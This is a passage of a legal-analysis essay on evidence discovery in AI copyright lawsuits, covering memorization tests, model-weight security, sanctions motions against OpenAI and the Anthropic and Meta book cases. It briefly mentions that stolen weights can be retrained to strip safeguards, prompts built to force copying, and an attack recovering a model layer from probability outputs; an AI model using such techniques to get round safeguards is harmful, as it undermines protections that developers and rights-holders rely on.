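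For the first Harry Potter book, the researchers recovered 76.8 percent of the text from Gemini and 70.3 percent from Grok, counting only long, nearly exact matches. In the most successful case, Claude produced 95.8 percent of a book. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, after about 4 percent in one example. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorized.

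The 4% result for GPT-4.1 may mean that the model had memorized little of the book, or that it had memorized more but refused to reproduce it. The probabilities could help show which. For Claude, a plaintiff would hardly need the weights, because the output already reproduced nearly the whole book. But OpenAI can object that nobody uses a chatbot this way, which is relevant to fair use even if the test proves memorization.

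The news publishers' tests raise the same issue. According to OpenAI, the 250 million prompts produced partial copies of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works owned by the publishers whose experts ran the tests, and the experts recovered an average of less than 4.4 percent of each of those works. In a separate study, OpenAI's expert submitted more than 9,400 prompts meant to force copying of 19 articles, and ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3 percent of their content.

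These figures come from one side's brief, and they measure what the experts extracted, which may be less than the models had memorized. The percentages are small, but the case concerns about 10.8 million articles, and 1 percent of that is 108,000. Still, the figures suggest that OpenAI's models reproduce news articles much less readily than Llama 3.1 70B reproduces Harry Potter. Passage probabilities could show how much of that difference is due to memorization and how much to safeguards.

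### The security case against handing over a copy

In *Tremblay*, OpenAI objected unsuccessfully that a copy would sit on a less secure system. That objection is stronger for weights than for training data, because a thief who has the weights can run the finished model without having to train one. The thief can also train it further to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw access or see how the model is used.

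A copy of a model's weights would be easy to move. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive or transfer in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. The first level stops amateurs, the second stops professionals looking for easy targets, and the third stops criminal groups and insiders. The fourth stops most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and the fifth stops most of their highest-priority operations. RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Giving a copy to a law firm would put the weights on another system and let more people access them.

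AI companies have made commitments to protect model weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend protection for models with dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's framework requires stronger security at higher levels of capability. These policies are voluntary and the companies can revise them, so they do not bind a judge. But they help a company show that it was concerned about protecting its weights before the lawsuit.

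Courts can punish anyone who misuses evidence under a protective order, but the order cannot stop a skilled hacker. In 2016, federal prosecutors charged three men with hacking New York law firms and trading on confidential information about mergers. Parties can also disclose evidence by mistake, as Meta did with the Fox license. The plaintiffs could set those documents aside, but if an expert accidentally put a model's weights online, strangers might copy them within minutes.

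The age of the models weakens the security argument, however. The authors' case against OpenAI concerns seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and anyone can now download more capable ones from other companies. A leak of GPT-3.5 would therefore add little to what criminals can already do. OpenAI could still argue that the weights would reveal how it designs its models, but the usual confidentiality rules can address that trade-secret concern more easily than a threat to public safety.

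### Getting the probabilities without a copy

If a plaintiff wants to know only how likely a model is to reproduce certain passages, its experts could find out from a full copy of the weights, but they would also gain access to all the model's other capabilities. Under Judge Ray's approach to source code, the plaintiff would first have to try less sensitive methods, and three are available.

One option is **supervised access**, in which the plaintiff's expert runs the calculations on a machine that the company controls. The expert chooses the passages, writes the code and sees the results directly. The rules for source code would have to change, because a standalone computer cannot run a very large model. A model with two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 networked Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The company would have to isolate that cluster from its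 other systems. Supervised access could also lead to disputes like those over the training-data sandbox.

Another option is a **neutral expert**. Rule 706 allows a judge to appoint an expert, whom the parties ordinarily pay in shares that the judge sets. The expert could receive the passages confidentially from the plaintiff, run them through the model at the company's premises and report the probabilities to both sides. This works well if neither side trusts the other to do the test. But the judge would have to find someone who understands large models and has no ties to the industry, which is the same problem that the OpenAI order creates for the plaintiffs' experts. The plaintiff would also have less freedom to follow up an unexpected result.

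In the least intrusive method, the plaintiff sends a list of passages and a program, and the company's own staff run the program in the company's data center and return the probabilities. For a novel, the output would be about 130,000 numbers, small enough for a spreadsheet. The weights never leave the data center, and the plaintiff reveals little by sending the passages, since the complaint has already identified the works.

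The cost would be manageable even for the news publishers. If their 10.8 million articles average 800 words, they contain about 11 billion tokens, and processing each article once would cost about $28,000 at the $2.50 per million tokens that OpenAI charged developers for text sent to GPT-4o. This estimate uses retail prices and excludes the engineers' time, but it is far below the $800,000 worth of queries that the Times said it needed in 2024.

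The weakness of this method is that the plaintiff must trust the company to use the right model and report the results honestly. The court can reduce that problem in several ways:

- The company can compute a hash of the weights, which would change if anyone altered the file, and state under oath which model it identifies.
- The plaintiff can include test passages, such as well-known public-domain texts that the model should score highly and newly written ones that it should not.
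- An outside expert can rerun a random selection of the passages at the data center and compare the results.

The company would also have to limit the output. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider with enough detailed probability data could reconstruct one layer of some OpenAI models for less than $20. A program that reports only the probability of each token in the requested passages reveals much less about the model than one that also reports the probability of every alternative token.

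If a plaintiff needs only passage probabilities, it should be enough for the company to compute them with these checks. Supervised access becomes worthwhile if the checks fail or if the expert needs to experiment with the model, for example by retraining it to see whether it has memorized text that it refuses to output. The expert can do this on a copy inside the company's data center. If the company refused all of these methods, the judge could treat the plaintiff's claims about memorization as established instead of ordering the company to hand over the weights.

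## Lost or withheld evidence: spoliation and sanctions

Missing evidence is harder for a judge to deal with than an open refusal to produce it, because the judge must first find out what happened to the evidence. Suppose ChatGPT once reproduced a Times article for a user. OpenAI may have erased that chat, compressed it and moved it to offline storage that cannot be searched, or kept a searchable copy in a dataset it never disclosed to the plaintiffs.

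In a sanctions motion filed on July 9, 2026, the news plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of erasing chats, compressing evidence and failing to disclose a dataset. Of these, only erasure destroys evidence, and it is spoliation only if OpenAI had a duty to keep the chats. Compressed evidence takes longer and costs more to find, so a judge can often solve the problem by making the company pay to retrieve it. A company can hand over an undisclosed dataset late, but by then its opponent may have spent months on slower methods.

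### What Rule 37 lets a judge do

| Part of the rule | When it applies | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| 37(b) | A party disobeys a discovery order | Treat facts as established, exclude evidence, bar a claim or defense, or decide the case against the party |
| 37(c)(1) | A party fails to disclose evidence or correct an earlier answer | Exclude the evidence, or impose most of the 37(b) sanctions |
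| 37(d) | A party's witness misses a deposition, or the party ignores a request | Impose most of the 37(b) sanctions |
| 37(e)(1) | A party loses electronic records it should have kept, and this harms its opponent | Take measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
| 37(e)(2) | A party loses such records and meant to deprive its opponent of them | Tell the jury to presume the records were unfavorable, or decide the case against the party |

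Rule 37(b) sanctions require that a party disobeyed a court order, but not that it acted with bad intent. The federal courts in New York consider how willful the disobedience was, how long it lasted, whether the court had warned the party, and whether a lighter sanction would work. The News Plaintiffs cite rulings that imposed sanctions for mere negligence. Under Rules 37(b) and 37(d), the party at fault must also pay the expenses it caused, unless its conduct was substantially justified or an award would be unjust.

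Rule 37(e) has stricter conditions. It applies only if the party lost the records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and further discovery cannot restore or replace them. The committee that drafted the current version warned judges not to use (e)(1) to impose what amounts to an (e)(2) sanction without finding intent. But it accepted that a judge might exclude specific evidence that the lost records could have contradicted. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York held that a party seeking an (e)(2) sanction need only show that intent was more likely than not.

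### What the news plaintiffs want and how OpenAI answers

The plaintiffs ask the court to do five things:

1. Bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations for any purpose.
2. Find that ChatGPT's logs include, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their works and use of them through retrieval.
3. Bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise.
4. Tell the jury that these findings bind it.
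5. Make OpenAI pay the lawyers' fees, experts' fees and other costs of obtaining the evidence.

The plaintiffs also want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. They would still use the 20 million conversations themselves to show how ChatGPT works, but not how often it copies. They do not seek sanctions against Microsoft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

OpenAI filed its opposition in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI argued that the plaintiffs had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine discovery practices. OpenAI had answered the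 individual claims more specifically in earlier letters and statements in court.

Judge Wang had told the parties to propose a briefing schedule, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). No ruling on the motion was public by early December 2026, and the requests for summary judgment were also pending.

### Deleted logs

The plaintiffs say that after the Times sued in December 2023, OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs, along with billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had held with ChatGPT's history turned off. On January 23, 2024, the Times wrote to remind OpenAI to preserve the models' output. OpenAI has argued that the deleted chats cannot matter much compared with the tens of billions it kept.

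The plaintiffs' own estimate of how many conversations bear on their claims implies that each billion deleted chats included 10,000 to 60,000 relevant ones, far fewer than remain in OpenAI's archive. Deleting consumer chats therefore did serious harm only if those chats differed from the ones that remain. Judge Wang ordered sampling to test this, and OpenAI carried it out, but the result is redacted in the public copy of the motion. Almost no API data remains for such a comparison.

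The plaintiffs say OpenAI also kept deleting chats after the preservation order of May 13, 2025. Vincent Monaco, the OpenAI engineer who had signed five declarations for the court, answered questions about this at a deposition in April 2026, but most of his answers are redacted in the public copy. The plaintiffs say OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard, and took no steps to do so. This is hard to reconcile with Judge Wang's finding in May 2025 that OpenAI had begun to comply, and with the agreement that ended the order, which covered chats the company had already set aside. Perhaps OpenAI preserved some kinds of deleted chats but not others.

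The public copy does not give the dates of the deletions, which determine whether the order covered them. The plaintiffs chose the 20 million conversations in August 2025, and OpenAI's duty under the order to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26. The order therefore required OpenAI to keep a copy of any chosen chat that a user deleted in early September. OpenAI broke no order if it failed to keep one deleted in October, though it still had its ordinary duty to preserve evidence that its opponent had specifically selected. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Wang called compliance with her order an "ongoing issue".

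### Compressed logs

OpenAI keeps new logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then compresses or deletes them. The plaintiffs say OpenAI has compressed consumer logs at least 24 times since the Times sued, or about once a month. They first made this complaint in a letter described in MediaPost's *Publishers ask judge to sanction OpenAI*.

Compressed logs are not lost, since OpenAI decompressed 20 million of them to make the sample, so Rule 37(e) should not apply. The better complaint is that each month OpenAI failed to search the logs before compressing them, when searching would have been easier. In January 2025 the plaintiffs asked OpenAI to preserve the logs that contained their content. OpenAI replied that it lacked the "preexisting technological functionality" to pick out those conversations.

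The plaintiffs now cite three kinds of search that OpenAI ran. It searched conversations for its own tests of regurgitation. Soon after the suit was filed, it searched its API logs for the examples of copying attached to the Times's complaint. It also searched the 30-day tables for the sampling exercise that Judge Wang ordered. The last two searches suggest that OpenAI could search recent logs for specific content, at least on a limited scale. If it could also have done this every month for the plaintiffs' articles, its January 2025 answer was seriously misleading. A fitting remedy for the compression itself would be making OpenAI pay to retrieve more of the archive.

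### The replaced conversations

OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million chosen conversations because users had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a "processing error". The plaintiffs put the total at over two million, or 10 percent. The figures in the public copy add up to about 1.7 million, or 8.7 percent, if the deletions were only slightly above a million.

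Replacing a million conversations at random would hardly matter. By the plaintiffs' estimate, they would contain 10 to 60 relevant ones, out of 200 to 1,200 in the whole sample. But if deleted chats were five times as likely as others to be relevant, the missing million would have contained 50 to 300, and the sample would noticeably understate the copying.

The plaintiffs say that the processing error's substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT used retrieval. The cause of the error and their expert's figures are redacted in the public copy. If, for example, retrieval conversations made up a tenth of the sample, or two million, and every error fell on one of them, the sample would have lost 37 percent of its retrieval conversations. If the errors fell at random, it would have lost under 4 percent.

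OpenAI could show which is closer to the truth by counting the retrieval conversations among the 731,402 failed records, if it still has them. This matters because the 88 million earlier logs contain no retrieval conversations. Apart from some logs that OpenAI produced in May 2026, the plaintiffs have only the 20 million to show how ChatGPT used their websites.

### Project Giraffe

Project Giraffe is OpenAI's internal work on preventing regurgitation. The plaintiffs' account of it comes mostly from Monaco's April deposition. They say the work began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and led to a filter that can block copied text. To build and test the filter, OpenAI made tools to find the plaintiffs' articles in its training data, remove personal details from conversations, and evaluate the model's output. It then narrowed the set of Times articles to those the model was likely to repeat.

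By June 2023 OpenAI had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations for this work. A second set held 10 million. OpenAI ran one evaluation in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times complained to the company about its use of articles, and ran more in 2024.

The plaintiffs learned of the project gradually. In June 2024 the word "Giraffe" appeared in a list of search terms attached to an email. A year later they asked for the dataset that turned out to hold the 78 million conversations. OpenAI's lawyer replied that they were "mistaken" to believe it contained a regurgitation analysis of real conversations. *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* (Moreno, 2026) reports that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in February 2026 to answer questions about the project. In March she ordered it to produce both sets.

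OpenAI argued that the 78 million conversations were not a new source, because they came from the same larger set as the 20 million. It called them unrepresentative and said it would need to protect users' privacy before releasing them. It also told the court that the Giraffe evaluations addressed a different but "closely related" question from the plaintiffs'.

On May 18, 2026, OpenAI wrote that the dataset had been available on the plaintiffs' training-data inspection machine since April 2025. If so, OpenAI did not withhold the file itself. But it had opposed production for months, partly on privacy grounds, which makes little sense if the plaintiffs' experts could already open the file. Access was also of limited use to experts who did not know what the file contained.

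### What OpenAI said about its ability to search

The table compares OpenAI's statements with the plaintiffs' account of the April 2026 testimony. The public copy of the motion redacts most of Monaco's actual words.

| Date | OpenAI's statement | The plaintiffs' account of the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | Its lawyers told Judge Wang that it had no tools to search the training data efficiently | OpenAI had built tools to search that data for the plaintiffs' content |
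| May 23, 2025 | Monaco declared that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of chat logs for specific content | OpenAI could search its chat logs and had already done so |
| August 4, 2025 | Monaco declared that 20 million records was far more than he had ever scrubbed with the tool he planned to use | OpenAI had already scrubbed a set of 78 million |
| February 12, 2026 | OpenAI wrote that it had not searched the 78 million logs for something the public copy redacts | Redacted |

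OpenAI's statements could all be literally true. The May declaration was about OpenAI's full archive after decompression, and the August one was about a single tool. An engineer can truthfully say that no system exists to search 60 billion records even if the company has searched a prepared set of 78 million.

But the court was deciding how large a sample to order and who should search it, and a ready set of 78 million scrubbed conversations was obviously relevant to both. OpenAI opposed a sample of 120 million partly because of the technical costs. The 1993 committee note to Rule 37 cautions against reading discovery requests in a "hypertechnical" way to avoid disclosure. On the public record, OpenAI's conduct seems hard to call candid, though whether it was dishonest depends on testimony only the court and the parties can read.

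### What Judge Wang has found

Most of the motion's claims remain allegations, but Judge Wang has ruled on part of Monaco's first deposition. Monaco testified as OpenAI's corporate representative on January 27, 2026, on three topics related to regurgitation and Project Giraffe. After reviewing the transcript and video, Wang ruled on April 7 that Monaco "was not properly or sufficiently prepared".

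Monaco estimated that he had spent two to five hours preparing, and he had spoken only to lawyers. He said "don't know" more than 40 times. He could not say whether the filter included the Times's articles, and could name only three people on the project besides himself and lawyers. Judge Wang also found that OpenAI's lawyer had objected more than 200 times, and that the objections "unnecessarily delayed and impeded" the deposition.

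A company is generally held to its representative's answers, including "I don't know", if it prepared the witness properly. If it didn't, the other side can get more testimony. OpenAI agreed to another three and a half hours, and the July motion relies on testimony from that session, which was held the next day.

Judge Wang put off any decision on sanctions and wrote that it was unclear whether poor preparation or a misunderstanding of the rule had caused the bad answers. She said she might impose a monetary sanction or recommend treating certain answers as OpenAI's admissions. She has not ruled that OpenAI lied to the court or broke the preservation order. She said at a hearing, not in a written order, that 19 billion redactions had made the sample "unusable".

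### Which sanctions the evidence supports

The request for the costs of Monaco's second deposition is the strongest. The finding is already on the record, and New York federal judges treat an unprepared corporate representative as one who failed to appear, which allows sanctions under Rule 37(d). The plaintiffs also want the costs of inspecting training data in San Francisco for nine months, from the September 2024 hearing until OpenAI produced its own search results. They have a fair claim to only some of that money, because they would have needed some inspection anyway to check OpenAI's searches.

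Barring OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations is also reasonable if Judge Wang finds that the company broke the May order. This sanction fits the drafters' example of excluding evidence that the lost records might have contradicted. The exclusion would hurt OpenAI, which has cited a count of verbatim passages in a sample of logs in its defense.

A finding of "substantial and systematic" regurgitation would be much harder to justify. It would decide one of the main disputed facts in the case, although the plaintiffs' own estimate implies that relevant conversations are rare, and they can now count copied passages in 88 million earlier logs. Rule 37(e)(1) allows only measures that cure the prejudice, so the plaintiffs would need to prove either disobedience serious enough to justify that finding under Rule 37(b) or intent under Rule 37(e)(2).

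OpenAI can argue that it lacked intent because it deleted chats under a policy it had described to the Times's lawyers in February 2024. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI misled the court about searching while the deletions continued. They also cite a 2021 decision in which Judge Stein wrote that a judge may infer intent from a failure to preserve evidence, even if the party offers a credible explanation. A narrower finding, limited to retrieval, would fit the harm better, because the other logs cannot supply the missing evidence on retrieval.

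### OpenAI's deleted LibGen data

In the authors' case, OpenAI's reasons for deleting data from LibGen may matter more than the data itself. The company's in-house lawyers discussed the deletion with staff, and on November 24, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over those messages. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she wrote they were "likely probative of willfulness". A finding of willfulness would raise the maximum damages for each book. She rejected OpenAI's claim that the messages were privileged, Law360 reported.

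Relevance alone does not defeat attorney-client privilege. A company can lose the privilege if its defense is that it believed in good faith that its conduct was lawful, and its lawyers' advice helped form that belief. It can also lose the privilege if it used the advice to commit a crime or fraud. The authors suing Meta have made the crime-fraud argument to try to obtain a redacted document about the approval of Meta's downloads. Magistrate Judge Hixson rejected that challenge, and in June 2026 he rejected further challenges, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026).

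The messages could show that OpenAI deleted the books because it feared a copyright suit, or because it had no further use for them. Fear of a suit would help the authors argue that OpenAI knew its copying was risky and that its duty to preserve the data had already begun. An innocent reason would weaken both arguments.

Some of the LibGen data evidently survived, since OpenAI had produced two datasets, LibGen 1 and 2, in the California authors' case by January 2025. In December 2025 the authors asked the district judge to leave Judge Wang's order in place, according to Law360. The news plaintiffs wrote in July 2026 that the authors planned to file their own spoliation motion over the destruction of books-related data.

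### Meta's nine terabytes and missing command records

*Kadrey v. Meta* began on July 7, 2023, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. On or about July 13, Meta deleted nine terabytes of shadow-library data, which would be about 1.8 million books at 5 megabytes a file. On October 19, 2026, Judge Hixson ordered Meta to explain how it had acquired the data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). He also ordered Meta to name everyone who approved downloading shadow-library datasets containing the works of one plaintiff, Entrepreneur Media. In the same order, he ended the dispute over the Fox license by requiring the plaintiffs to destroy their unredacted copies.

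A deletion six days after the complaint looks suspicious, but the date does not prove spoliation, because Meta may not yet have known of the suit or had reason to expect one. It also matters whether the data can be replaced. Other copies of the books exist, so losing the files themselves may do little harm. But the authors' remaining claims are that Meta shared books with others while downloading them by torrent. Evidence of that would be in records of how Meta obtained the files and what its computers uploaded, which another copy of LibGen could not supply.

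*Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion for Leave to Obtain Discovery* (2025) cites testimony that Meta could not find evidence of what one employee had downloaded from LibGen. The plaintiffs' expert, David Choffnes, analyzed logs that Meta produced and concluded that they were an incomplete record of its torrenting in late 2022.

Meta had also set aside some documents during discovery and disclosed them only in February 2025, after discovery had closed. Judge Chhabria asked each side to propose a remedy and chose the authors' proposal, which gave them limited further discovery on torrenting. He was less sympathetic at a hearing that November, when he told the authors' lawyers that their side was the "primary reason" the record might be incomplete, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Wary of Authors' Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025).

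The newest dispute is over command history files, which record what someone typed on a computer. They could show which torrent program an employee ran and whether the settings limited uploads. PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026) summarizes the two sides' positions in early October. The authors say the court has twice ordered Meta to produce these files and that Meta has produced none from its servers. They want the judge to make Meta state in writing whether and when it deleted any. Meta says it has searched the available devices and backups of four of the six named employees and is still searching its servers. It also says the orders do not require a written explanation. The court had not ruled at the time of the report.

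Command histories can disappear without anyone deciding to delete them. Many Linux systems keep only the most recent few hundred or few thousand commands, and a temporary cloud machine may lose its history when it shuts down. But the authors suing Meta say that its largest torrenting took place in spring 2024, months after they filed their case, when the company should already have told staff to save such records.

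Meta says it has produced other logs showing the commands used for its cloud downloads. If those logs include the upload settings, they replace the missing files, and Rule 37(e) gives the authors no remedy. If they do not, Meta will have to explain why it failed to keep the files while defending a lawsuit over pirated books.

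## What the discovered evidence has shown

Despite disputes over missing evidence, both sides in the OpenAI copyright litigation say they have enough to win without a trial. Judge Stein had not ruled on their motions by late November 2026, so accounts of what discovery showed in that case still come from the parties. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* have already relied on discovered facts in their opinions.

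### How often ChatGPT repeated articles and books

OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim passages, according to the company's September brief in the news cases. OpenAI also reported the rates the plaintiffs' experts found. It repeated the count of 24 on October 23, when it opposed the publishers' own motion (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). A separate brief in the authors' case covers books. The last column of the table scales each rate to a sample of 20 million.

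| Whose expert | Works | Reported rate | Conversations per 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All news plaintiffs' articles | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | Their own articles | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | Its own articles | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Its own articles | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | Its own articles | 0.000002% | 0.4 |
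| OpenAI | The authors' books | 0.00007% | 14 |
| The authors | Their own books | 0.00003% | 6 |

The rate from The Intercept's expert works out to 0.4 of a conversation in 20 million, so its denominator must be larger. Two conversations in the 108 million covered by Judge Wang's two orders would fit. The paper's figure does come from that larger set, in which it reports 31 cases.

The news plaintiffs' four rates add up to about 28 per 20 million, close to OpenAI's 24, so the two sides nearly agree on how often the conversations contain word-for-word copies. They dispute whether the conversations are representative and whether word-for-word copies are the right thing to count.

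The passages are short. The longest that the experts found in the news cases had 29 and 43 words. In the authors' case, where OpenAI's expert also counted near-verbatim passages, 12 of the 14 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI adds that none was more than 0.017 percent of a book. That figure seems too low, because the book containing the 122-word passage would need at least about 700,000 words. If the correct figure is 0.17 percent, the book would need only about 72,000 words, an ordinary length for a novel.

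OpenAI's public brief in the news cases does not give the minimum length of the passages its expert counted. A lower minimum would catch more copies but also more common phrases. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited the plaintiffs' estimate that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations might support their claim, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample. The expert's count of 24 is 8 to 50 times lower. Part of the gap may reflect different definitions, since the earlier estimate was of answers containing the plaintiffs' content.

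The publishers also accuse ChatGPT of closely summarizing their articles, which a count of verbatim matches cannot measure. OpenAI replies that Judge Stein has held that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. Fiction is different because its author invented the events. In October 2025, Stein let the authors' claims over ChatGPT's answers go forward, relying on two answers about George R.R. Martin's novels (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025)). That ruling decided only whether the complaint was adequate.

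### Scaling the count to all of OpenAI's stored conversations

Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million. If copying is rare and each case is independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is 15.4 to 35.7 per 20 million, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million. At these rates, OpenAI's store of about 60 billion records would contain about 72,000 conversations with a verbatim passage, with a range of about 46,000 to 107,000.

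This range accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 20 million conversations resemble the rest. The News Plaintiffs have asked for sanctions partly because they say OpenAI's deletions and substitutions distorted the sample. The sample also excludes business and API customers and ends in November 2024.

If users were more likely to delete conversations that copied an article, the true rate, counting deleted chats, would be higher than the sample's. In the earlier illustration the true rate was 1.4 times the sample's, which here would mean about 1.7 per million.

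Retrieval could matter more. Suppose that 5 percent of the sampled conversations used retrieval but 15 percent of those in the store did, and that copying was ten times as common when ChatGPT had just fetched the page. The store's rate of copying would then be 1.6 times the sample's (2.35 ÷ 1.45), and the estimate would rise to about 117,000, above the top of the range. OpenAI disputes that retrieval leads to much copying. It says the model limits how many words it uses from any one source, and that more than 96 percent of the copies the publishers attribute to retrieval were only short snippets in Microsoft's Bing search results.

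The output filter affects how to interpret the rate. OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether a word sequence is on a list. Engineers pass each listed sequence through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in a row of bits and switches that bit on. To check a new sequence, the program looks at the positions the same functions pick for it. The sequence is probably on the list if all those bits are on, and is not on the list if any bit is off. With ten bits per sequence and seven functions, the filter would wrongly match about 0.8 percent of unlisted sequences.

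OpenAI says it could not compare every answer with trillions of words of training data, so it listed only sequences its tests showed the models were more likely to repeat. It also removes duplicates from its training data and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The rate of 1.2 per million is therefore evidence of what users received after these measures and probably understates what the models had memorized.

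The earlier logs predate the filter, so they should show what happened without it. According to PPC Land, the parties' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations. If OpenAI's 24 are among them, the other 44 came from the 88 million earlier conversations, a rate of 0.5 per million. That is less than half the rate in the later sample, and the gap is too large to be chance. Two possible reasons are that the earlier logs contain no retrieval conversations and that OpenAI, which has called them unrepresentative, collected them for its own tests.

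OpenAI's expert reviewed all 68 and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63. OpenAI cites this finding in its defense against the claim that it removed bylines and copyright notices, because the publishers must show that the removal would help or hide infringement.

In January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug", and the logs support the claim that it is rare. The true rate would have to be eight times the measured one to reach one conversation in 100,000, and none of the adjustments above raises it nearly that much. But most of those 60 billion conversations had nothing to do with news. The rate would be much higher among people who were trying to read an article, and neither side has published separate figures for them. The count is also lower because most of the works are old. More than 95 percent of the Times articles in the suit predate OpenAI's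 founding in December 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981.

### What the experts extracted on purpose

Unlike the conversation logs, which record ordinary use, the experts' own prompts test what a model can be made to produce. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles, collected more than 68,000 answers and found no copying. The true rate could still be as high as 44 per million, so this test is much less precise than the search of the logs, but it does show that asking about an article rarely leads the model to reproduce its text.

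The plaintiffs' expert fed the models passages from the plaintiffs' books and told them to continue word for word. In more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest unbroken passage the models reproduced was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 percent of the book. That is much more than any user in the logs received, and it shows that at least one of the models had memorized several pages.

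OpenAI compares the results with *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the federal appeals court in New York held that Google's searchable book collection was fair use. In that case, experts extracted 16 percent of a book from Google's snippets. The publishers' experts recovered an average of less than 4.4 percent of each article for which they got any text. The comparison helps OpenAI, but it compares an average with the result for one book. An average that low could include a few articles that the models reproduced almost in full.

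### Anthropic's pirated and purchased books

The authors' 2024 complaint in *Bartz* concerned Books3, a pirated collection of about 197,000 books, but discovery revealed much larger downloads. In his June 2025 opinion, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had taken at least five million copies from LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. He also quoted an internal remark by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books lawfully.

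Anthropic later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often used ones. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. Judge Alsup held that this was fair use, because Anthropic had bought each copy and only replaced it with a digital one. He treated the pirated library as a separate use, which this reasoning did not justify. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, so how often it reproduced their text played no part in the ruling.

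The judge then certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in the two pirated collections. Each book needed a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. About 482,000 works qualified, roughly 7 percent of the seven million files. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, or about $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. Given those potential damages, the $1.5 billion settlement was a reasonable price for avoiding a trial.

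Evidence about files determined the number of works in the class, and evidence about what staff knew made maximum damages a real risk. Using Claude would not have revealed either kind of evidence.

### Meta's torrents and messages

In *Kadrey*, similar evidence led to a different result. According to Judge Chhabria's opinion, Meta had at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books in its datasets. Meta had considered spending up to $100 million on licenses, but gave up on them and used LibGen after staff had taken the question to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In a February 2025 filing, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had torrented at least 81.7 terabytes from shadow libraries through one site. At five megabytes a file, that would be about 16 million books, including duplicates.

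The messages showed that some employees were uneasy. One engineer wrote in 2023 that torrenting from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". The authors still lost their main claim, because Judge Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were used for and found the training transformative. He also found that Llama could not produce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to force copying. The authors therefore could not show that Llama replaced their books, and they presented too little evidence that it would flood the market with competing books.

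The messages may still matter to the authors' remaining claim, that Meta shared pirated books while torrenting them. But so far they show more about Meta's decision to use torrents than about what its computers uploaded.

### The books and articles OpenAI used

OpenAI does not dispute, for the purposes of its motion, that it used one or more of the authors' books in training. It says it used LibGen for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but for no other model in the case. The authors' account is more detailed but heavily redacted. According to the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), an employee first downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018, and two others later downloaded more by torrent. One of those two, Benjamin Mann, later co-founded Anthropic, and Judge Alsup's opinion identifies him as the person who downloaded Anthropic's LibGen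 books.

The authors allege that OpenAI hid the source of two training collections. Staff called them "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", but the company's 2020 paper on GPT-3 called them "Books1" and "Books2". OpenAI deleted the files in the summer of 2022. The authors attribute the deletion to legal concerns and say OpenAI has never deleted any other training collection.

The public copy of the authors' brief redacts the number of books, but the 2020 paper allows a rough estimate. It lists Books1 at 12 billion tokens and Books2 at 55 billion. At 130,000 tokens per 100,000-word novel, the two together would hold the text of about 515,000 novels. OpenAI may have downloaded many more files, since the paper's figures are for the data after processing.

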